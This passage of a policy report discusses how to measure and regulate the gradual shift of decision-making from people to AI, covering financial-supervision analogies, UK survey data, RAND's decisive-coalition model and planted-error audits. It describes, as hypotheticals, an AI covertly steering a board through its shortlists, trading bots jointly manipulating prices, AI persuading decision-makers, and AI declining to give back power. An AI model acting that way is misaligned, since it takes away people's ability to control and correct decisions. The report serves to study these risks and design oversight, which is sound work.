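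Individual rights protect this shared interest badly. People often don't know that AI affected them, or they suffer too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. They may also consent in return for personal gain, even though others bear part of the harm. The harm usually comes from widespread and repeated use, so each organisation can say that its contribution was small.

Smuha would therefore borrow mechanisms that don't depend on an injured person coming forward. Organisations would have to publish an assessment of a system's effects on society before they built or bought it, and the public could comment. An independent agency would monitor the accumulated effects of AI, much as the European Environment Agency reports on air and water. Anyone could request information about the systems public authorities use. People also wouldn't have to prove personal harm to challenge a decision that skipped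 the required steps.

The monitoring agency is the most useful of these for addressing gradual disempowerment, because it could add up figures that are spread across ministries. Public comment is more vulnerable than it was in 2021, because AI can now flood a consultation with plausible submissions.

Smuha's mechanisms would be much better at detecting a shift of work to AI than at limiting one. The article calls for standards based on outcomes, which could include a ceiling on AI's share of a function, but it does not propose one. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, agrees that AI's harms suit risk regulation, since they are systemic, occur at scale and are hard to trace to a cause. But Kaminski notes that this kind of law focuses heavily on impact assessments, and warns that it brings "policy baggage", meaning problems already familiar from other fields. NEPA is an example, since its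 assessments have grown longer over the decades but never require anyone to reject a project.

Smuha also concedes a more important difficulty, which is that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. Smuha suggests breaking such an interest into more concrete parts, as the non-profit World Justice Project does in its index of the rule of law.

### Supervising the financial system as a whole

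Financial regulators distinguish between the safety of each firm and the safety of the financial system. Suppose ten investment funds each hold £10 billion of the same bonds, and each has a rule to sell a tenth of its holding whenever the price falls by 5%. A supervisor who examined the funds one at a time would approve all of them, because the rule is prudent for any one fund. If a single fund sells £1 billion of bonds, the price might drop by another 0.5% and the selling would end there. But if all ten sell at once, the price drops by another 5%, which sets off the next round of selling.

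In the UK, the Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England looks for problems of this kind. Its job is to make sure the financial system can withstand shocks, according to Sky News' *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026). It can also act on totals, as it did in 2014 when it recommended that lenders limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of their new loans. In July 2025 it proposed letting individual lenders exceed 15%, as long as the share across all lenders stayed near that level.

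This mortgage rule is the closest thing in existing regulation to a cap on AI's share of a function. It limits certain loans to a share of the number of new mortgages. Each loan may be affordable for the borrower, but too many of them together would make the economy fragile. The EU's systemic-risk duties for AI models, by contrast, apply to one provider's model at a time.

The Bank has begun to study AI in the same way. A parliamentary committee had accused it of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations that would focus on "herding", in which many traders make the same move at once.

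Trading programs can also do harm together without being told to. A simulation at the Wharton business school found that AI trading programs could manipulate prices merely by responding to each other's moves, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). An inspector who reviewed only one program's trades might find nothing wrong.

### How much of UK finance AI decides

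The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, survey the industry's use of AI about every two years. They published the latest results, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down the results by how much freedom the agents have.

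| What the agents do | Share of firms that have them |
|---|---:|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

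These figures are better than those the EU's database or New York's inventory can provide, because they distinguish levels of autonomy and come from many firms at once.

The earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% is a share of uses, while the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether full autonomy has become more common. If every firm had 50 uses of AI and one of them was fully autonomous, 2% of uses would be fully autonomous, but 100% of firms would have at least one fully autonomous system.

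Neither unit measures how many decisions AI makes. A single autonomous fraud filter might check a million card payments a day, while the firm's other 49 uses each help someone write a report. The regulators could fix this by asking each firm how many credit, claims and payment decisions it made last year, and how many of those were made without a person taking part.

For now, the firms keep agents away from trades and payments out of their own caution. No cap on the use of agents appears in the survey, and firms could quickly drop that caution if a competitor did well without it.

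The survey found more change in who supplies the AI. Outside companies provided 53% of the systems firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, up from 73%. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The mix of firms differed between the two years, so the comparison is rough.

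### International indicators

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests measuring adoption through inventories of AI uses, sorted by activity and importance, and through the share of institutions that use AI for each purpose. Where those are unavailable, regulators could look at patents, job advertisements and spending on technology.

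For dependence on suppliers, the suggested indicators include:

- the share of AI applications that come from outside companies;
- the number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier, or on several closely connected ones;
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations need such a service;
- the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services, as a guide to how easily an institution could switch.

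The last of these concerns switching from one AI supplier to another, which is different from reversibility. The number of staff who have recently done the work without AI would better indicate whether people could take it back.

The Financial Stability Board also wants authorities to learn how much autonomy AI has in trading, lending and investment, because similar systems acting on their own may all move in the same direction. It has no direct measure of that danger yet, so it suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model instead.

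Actual monitoring lags well behind the list. The board received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and concluded that their efforts were "still at an early stage". Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. They also struggled with definitions. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as an outside product and others as their own. Financial regulators find AI hard to count even though they have legal powers over the firms they question and long experience of collecting data from them, so a ministry of social affairs will find it harder.

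### Trading halts

US stock exchanges automatically halt all trading when share prices fall past a set limit in a day. They introduced these halts after the crash of 1987 and tightened them after 6 May 2010, when prices fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. Under the levels in force since 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the exchanges halted trading at the 7% level on four days.

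A trading halt, like the sulphur cap, doesn't require finding anyone at fault. It applies to everyone, is triggered by moves in the whole market, and gives people time to think. That makes it an attractive model for AI, but it has two weaknesses when work is handed over gradually.

One problem with a stock market circuit breaker is that its trigger resets every morning. If the index fell by 1% a day for 60 trading days, it would lose 45% of its value without a single halt. AI's share of drafting in the benefits agency rose by 90 percentage points in four years, or just under two points a month. A rule that paused automation whenever the share rose by five points in a month would never have taken effect. To catch such a gradual rise, the trigger would have to compare the current share with a fixed starting point, which would make it a cap.

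The other is that an exchange can stop trading with little harm, since nobody has to trade on a particular afternoon, whereas benefit claims keep arriving. In the earlier staffing example, an agency that reviewed every AI draft for ten minutes needed 126 staff by year five. If it switched the AI off and those staff went back to spending an hour on each claim, they could decide about 208,000 of the year's 1,000,000 claims, and the other four-fifths would wait. A halt is only credible if the agency has kept enough people to do the work without the AI, so a law that provides for halts should also set a minimum number of trained staff.

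### The missing unit

Caps and halts work because people agree on what to count. Tons of sulphur dioxide from Ohio and Georgia can be added together, and so can pounds lost by different banks. Lost human influence has no such unit. In the invented government with ten services, an AI that ran the five busy ones would handle 95% of the transactions but only 28% of the decisions that need judgement. If a legislator capped AI's share at 50%, the government would be far over the limit when counting transactions but well below it when counting decisions that need judgement.

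It is also less clear with AI than with pollution that less is better. Reducing sulphur dioxide in the air is an improvement, apart from the cost of removing it, but a benefits office that uses less AI may simply make slower decisions and more mistakes. The right amount of AI is therefore probably well above zero, and nobody knows how much of the work AI could take over before people lost the ability to take it back.

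These problems are serious, but environmental regulators have dealt with milder versions of them. Congress based its sulphur limit on a round cut of 10 million tons from 1980 levels, not on an exact point at which lakes die, and the figure was as much a political bargain as a scientific finding. Climate regulators even had to construct their unit. They usually count a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on the warming each causes over a century. Over 20 years the figure would be around 80, but governments settled on a century by convention so that they would have one number.

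Methane and carbon dioxide both warm the planet, so the convention has a physical effect to approximate. A unit for human influence would need a similar basis, such as whether people could still change an outcome if they tried, which RAND's model is meant to measure. Until a unit is agreed, a legislature could cap several crude measures at once, such as the shares of decisions, staff hours and cases needing judgement that are handed to AI. An agency could still game any one of these caps, but it would be harder to game all three without leaving people a real part of the work.

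## RAND's model: measuring who can still decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring human influence by identifying the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision and counting how many of their members are people. Alvin Moon, a mathematician, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, work at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Anthropic's index grades how much of each task AI does, whereas the RAND model deals with who could change the result.

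### Decisive coalitions

The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group combines its members' preferences into a collective choice. A coalition is any set of members. It is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

Majority voting gives a simple case. In a group of n members, where n is odd, any m = (n + 1)/2 of them can settle a vote. Every minimal coalition therefore has m members, and the number of minimal coalitions is:

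n! ÷ (m! × (n − m)!)

For five members, m is 3 and the formula gives 120 ÷ (6 × 2), or ten.

Theorists have long used decisive coalitions to study how power concentrates. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that, under Arrow's 1951 theorem, a voting rule generally cannot satisfy several reasonable conditions unless it has a dictator. A dictator is a decisive coalition with one member, and *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses the word the same way. A standard proof shows that, under Arrow's conditions, any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller one, and repeats this step until one person remains. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* left open whether the theory's conditions suit groups that mix people and AI agents. Moon and Boudreaux apply the idea of coalitions to such groups.

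The RAND paper suggests tracking three metrics over time. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows whether many different groups can settle a matter or only a few. The size of the minimal coalitions shows how many members have to agree. Their composition shows how many of those members are people and how many are AI.

### A five-member board

Suppose a board of five people rules on benefit appeals by majority vote, and the government replaces its members with AI systems one at a time.

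| AI members | Human members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The board always has ten minimal coalitions of three, so replacing people with AI systems changes only who is in them. The first AI member takes one of the five seats but cuts the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. With two AI members, the three people can still overrule both if they all agree. With three AI members, the two remaining people can no longer overrule them, and the AI systems can decide a case without any person's vote.

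If each AI voted as the person it replaced would have, the board's rulings would be the same, and its records would show the same success rate for appeals and the same reasons for refusing them. The makeup of the coalitions still matters because it determines what would happen if people later disagreed with the AI. For example, three AI systems voting together could outvote two people on every ruling.

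The table treats all ten coalitions as equally important, which can be misleading. With three AI members, only one coalition in ten is all AI. But if the three are copies of the same model and always vote alike, that coalition forms in every vote. Treating them as a single member with three votes, who is decisive alone, would be more accurate.

Two copies already have a large advantage. Suppose each person is equally likely to vote for or against an appeal, independently of the others. On an all-human board, each member is on the winning side in about 69% of cases. Two AI copies that always vote together win whenever at least one of the three people agrees with them, which happens in 87.5% of cases. Anyone using the metrics on a real institution would need to find out which AI members share a model.

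### Removing people, adding AI and the end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power and change who belongs to the decisive groups. AI agenda control means AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

Replacing a board member with AI combines disenfranchisement and enfranchisement, but each can also happen alone. If two of the five people retire and the board abolishes their seats, with software taking over their preparatory work, any two of the remaining three can settle a case. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and each has two members instead of three. All of them are still entirely human, so a regulator who tracked only composition would miss the change.

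If all five people stay and two AI members join, the board has seven members and needs four votes. It then has 35 minimal coalitions, of which only five are all human. Nobody has lost a seat, and the coalitions are larger and more numerous, so the board looks healthier unless someone checks who is in them.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The loss could become permanent partly because those choices would include who gets to decide. The three copies on the appeals board have reached this state for appeals, though the government could still dissolve the board.

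Humans can still be in control when there is only one minimal coalition. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all twelve jurors. A president who alone controlled every ministry's AI would also be a single minimal coalition, and that is the concentration of power that worries Davidson. The end state therefore describes how concentrated power is, and the coalition's members show whether people as a whole, one person or AI holds it.

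In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be complicated and expensive. Only the first reason follows from the coalitions. People could lose these skills much earlier, while they still held every seat on every board, so a society far from the formal end state might still be unable to manage without AI.

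### When AI chooses the options

Suppose the board again has five human members and must choose one of 20 proposals for reforming a benefit. An AI reads all 20 and shortlists three, and the board picks one of those by majority vote. A count of the votes would still show ten minimal coalitions, all human.

The 20 proposals form 190 pairs. The board can choose between the two proposals in only three pairs, the ones where both are on the shortlist. In another 51, the AI has already chosen by shortlisting one proposal and dropping the other. In the remaining 136, it has dropped both.

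An AI that knew the members' preferences could even determine which proposal they adopt. Suppose it favours one that all five members would rank twelfth. If it shortlists that proposal with their fifteenth and nineteenth choices, all five will vote for the twelfth, and the minutes will record a unanimous human decision.

The coalition metrics can detect this if the count includes the shortlisting. To pass, a proposal needs both a place on the shortlist and three votes, so there are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of the AI and three people. If any three members can put a dropped proposal back, the ten all-human coalitions return, but this right is of little use to members who don't know what the AI dropped. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" for that reason.

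A board could test whether the AI's filter reflects members' wishes by adding one randomly chosen rejected proposal to each shortlist without telling members which it was. Suppose it did this for 200 shortlists, each with four proposals including the added one. If members chose the added proposal about 50 times, they would like the AI's rejects as much as its selections, and the filter would not reflect their wishes. If they almost never chose it, the filter would probably be saving them time while rarely removing proposals they would have chosen.

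Park (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a similar conclusion from economics in *Behavioural feasible set*. Park uses the distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision.

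Park adds that the organisation may not control the AI's selection either. The company that supplies a commercial model sets its values in training, and customers can adjust only their instructions and workflows. Suppose a model with neutral instructions recommends option B over option A with probability p, where p is above one half. Park calculates the smallest shift in its behaviour that would bring it to the point of favouring A, which simplifies to:

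minimum shift = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

The shift is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0.51 if p is 90%, 1.61 if p is 99% and 2.76 if p is 99.9%. If training limits the shift to 1, a customer could reverse at most the 90% preference, however well it wrote its instructions.

Park tested models on 20 invented business decisions with two options each, using Meta's Llama before and after alignment training and commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The aligned Llama was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change. The commercial models were at least as rigid. Some rigidity is useful because it stops a customer from talking a model into recommending something dangerous. But a ministry that finds its AI keeps dropping one kind of proposal may be unable to fix this without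 changing supplier.

Even with shortlisting included, the three routes don't cover AI that changes what people want. Social choice theory studies how to combine preferences and usually takes those preferences as given. If all five members consult the same AI assistant and it gradually persuades them to adopt its view, they keep their seats and votes and can still choose among all 20 proposals. Whether this is manipulation or good advice depends on how the assistant persuaded them, which counting coalitions can't show.

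### The right to say no and its use

The metrics are harder to apply to an office than to a board, because few offices give AI a formal vote. In the invented benefits agency, a reviewer could reject any AI draft in both year one and year five, so formally the reviewer is a decisive coalition of one for every claim. A count based on formal powers would show complete human control in both years.

Counting every unchanged draft as the AI's decision would be just as wrong. The decision is still the reviewer's if they would have rejected a bad draft. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. This information is much easier to collect than data on coalitions, although the override rate is as ambiguous as the agency's overturn rate.

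*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the broader objection that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, a team that uses AI to write all its code may be achieving more of what it wants than ever. Boudreaux told RAND that his own agency had grown in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

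The coalition metrics partly answer this objection. If each board member uses AI to understand a 400-page file, every member has adopted AI, but all ten minimal coalitions are still human and the members probably understand the case better. Unlike a measure of adoption, the coalition metrics distinguish this board from one that has handed its cases to AI, as long as the assistants aren't quietly choosing the options or the members' opinions.

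Kulveit and colleagues also listed this distinction among their research priorities, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They wanted ways to tell useful support from the displacement of human influence, and to find the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened. The arms-control paper argues that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI alone. Moon and Boudreaux offer a candidate, although their metrics measure power over decisions rather than whether AI helps people get what they want.

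The LessWrong post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI and checks on whether they can predict important features of its behaviour. An AI that gives people powerful controls without explaining how they work has not empowered them much. An agency could give caseworkers 100 files and ask them what the AI will recommend for each. Caseworkers who predict well at least understand the system they are supposed to correct.

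People can also report that they feel disempowered, but their reports would miss some of the most serious cases. Boudreaux expects disempowerment to feel like a convenience or a relief, and board members can't complain about proposals they never saw. Observing real use, as *Who's in Charge?* does, provides better evidence than opinion surveys, but it doesn't show who controls a ministry.

### Planted errors

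The post's most practical suggestion is to send reviewers examples they should flag and count how many they miss. This would resolve the ambiguity in the benefits agency's 2% overturn rate. The table shows two ways the agency could reach that rate in year five, when reviewers see 950,000 AI drafts. It assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct draft.

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who approve out of habit |
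|---|---:|---:|
| AI drafts that are wrong | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers catch | 100% | 20% |
| Overturn rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that reach claimants | 0 | 76,000 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 500 | 500 | 100 |

The agency's ordinary records would be identical in the two cases, but 500 planted errors would separate them easily. They would also let the agency estimate how often the AI is wrong:

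share of drafts that are wrong = overturn rate ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 20% of the planted errors, the estimate of the AI's error rate is 2% ÷ 20%, or 10%. With 500 planted drafts, the margin of error on the 20% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the AI's true error rate would probably be between 8.5% and 12%. A test of this size is practical for an agency with 950,000 drafts a year, as long as it removes the planted drafts before they reach anyone.

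Airports already use the method. Their X-ray machines can insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags, and supervisors see how many each screener catches. The mammography experiment tested people in a similar way in a laboratory, by giving them deliberately wrong suggestions.

The calculation depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. An agency can easily invent a draft with the wrong date of birth, but reviewers who catch it may still miss a plausible misreading of a medical report. Someone who benefits from good results could also make the errors too obvious, so an outside body should write them.

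A commenter on the post pointed out that such tests focus on expected kinds of failure and overlook institutional incentives. A reviewer may spot an error and stay silent because admitting it would expose the agency to a lawsuit. The agency may also respond too slowly to a correct warning. To detect these problems, testers would have to follow each planted error after the review and check whether the agency would have changed the decision in time.

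### Putting the recommendations into practice

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop evaluations of how AI affects human decision-making, and that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations monitor who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, and test whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. Of these four recommendations, only the minimum level of participation would limit delegation directly.

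A legislator would first have to choose whether the minimum should ensure that AI never decides without a person or that people can always decide without AI. The table shows how many AI members each rule would allow on a five-member board.

| Minimum requirement | If three votes decide | If four votes decide |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every decisive coalition includes a person | 2 | 3 |
| People can decide without AI | 2 | 1 |

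If a board has two human and three AI members and needs four votes to decide, the two people can block anything together. The board therefore satisfies the rule that every coalition must include a person. But the two people can't pass anything without AI votes, including a motion to remove the AI members. A rule meant to keep delegation reversible should therefore require that people can decide without AI.

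A minimum based on human presence would also share the weakness of the sign-off rules for health insurers, since a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim still counts as present. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting reviewers towards the minimum only if they catch a set share of planted errors.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards and guidance, could add the composition of coalitions to the risks it covers. This would give organisations a common way to count. But NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, so a mandatory minimum would have to come from a legislature or regulator.

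RAND is developing "agency audits" for the proposed evaluations. Boudreaux hopes that governments, companies and researchers will use them to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, much as they now test whether a model could help with a cyberattack. An audit could show whether a model tends to drop certain options or resists changing a recommendation, as in Park's experiments. But auditors would also have to examine each institution that uses the model, because one ministry might use it to summarise files while another lets it decide claims.

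To audit a formal board, auditors would need little more than the voting rules, the list of members and the names of the models. To audit an office, they would need to know which software accounts can issue a decision without anyone's approval, how long reviewers spend on each case, and how often reviewers catch planted errors. To check for agenda control, they would also need the options the AI rejected. An office may keep only the final shortlist, so any audit law should require it to keep the rejected options.

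Chan and colleagues propose metrics of automated AI research and see roles for companies, governments and independent organisations in collecting them. The work could be divided the same way here, but an institution shouldn't write its own planted errors or decide which of its reviewers count as having real influence. National audit offices are well suited to both jobs for government bodies, because they often have legal access to records and experience of examining how agencies work. An outside auditor would need similar access to do them for private companies.

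Repeating the audit every year would produce the record that Moon and Boudreaux want. The arms-control paper suggests that forecasting from such a record, or long-term studies, might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects occur. Counting all-human coalitions gives earlier warning than counting all-AI ones. If the appeals board replaced one human member with an AI each year, the number of all-human coalitions would fall from ten to four to one over two years, while the number of all-AI coalitions would stay at zero.

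Someone must also compare institutions. Suppose the same AI model holds two seats on each of 200 five-member boards. A separate audit of each board would find that the model has no majority and that the three people can overrule it. Combining the audits would show that one model is on the winning side in 87.5% of cases across the country, if the people vote as in the earlier example.

Testing reversibility requires evidence about what staff can do as well as who holds decision rights. Moon and Boudreaux say organisations would have to maintain expertise, institutional knowledge and ways for people to deliberate together. An agency could test this each year by giving staff 1,000 ordinary claims to decide without AI, then comparing their speed and accuracy with the previous year's. The exercise would also give newer caseworkers some of the practice they no longer get from routine work.

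### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose measuring how AI changes the power that groups of people have over one another. They begin with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, they define power as a relation between human actors in which one actor's wishes affect what another does.

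For each pair, the index would record six things about A's power over B:

- the resources A can draw on, such as data or money;
- the means by which A uses them, such as passing a law;
- the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect;
- how much A changes the probability of each action by B;
- what it costs A to exert influence;
- what it costs B to comply.

Group A's power over group B differs from B's power over A, so four groups have 12 such relations, and even the simplest version would contain 72 entries. Kim and colleagues warn against reducing power to one number, since a company's wealth and a government's right to legislate may not be comparable. In their preliminary analysis, the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and the technology sector is gaining power.

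The coalition metrics are better at detecting a transfer of power from people to AI, while the index is better at detecting concentration of power among people. Suppose a ministry builds its own AI and lets it decide every claim. The composition of the ministry's decisive coalitions would change completely, but the index might not change, because the power still belongs to the government group. Now suppose 50 ministries keep people in charge of all their decisions but come to depend on one company's AI for information. The formal coalitions would stay the same, but the index should record the company's growing power over the government.

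The index also relies more on judgement. Anyone who knows a board's voting rules will calculate the same minimal coalitions, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much a technology company influences a government. Kim and colleagues propose to settle the index's design through the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's views. They think anonymity is especially important because some participants will have power over others, and a charity's representative might not openly contradict a large company.

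Neither approach has a track record in real institutions yet. Kim and colleagues set out a concept and a way to develop it, but calculate no scores. Boudreaux describes adding AI members to modelled groups and watching how the coalitions changed. RAND was still developing its audits in June 2026. An appeals board with published voting rules would be an easy place to start, but a benefits office would be a more useful test because auditors would have to find out whether the people with the right to say no still exercise that right.
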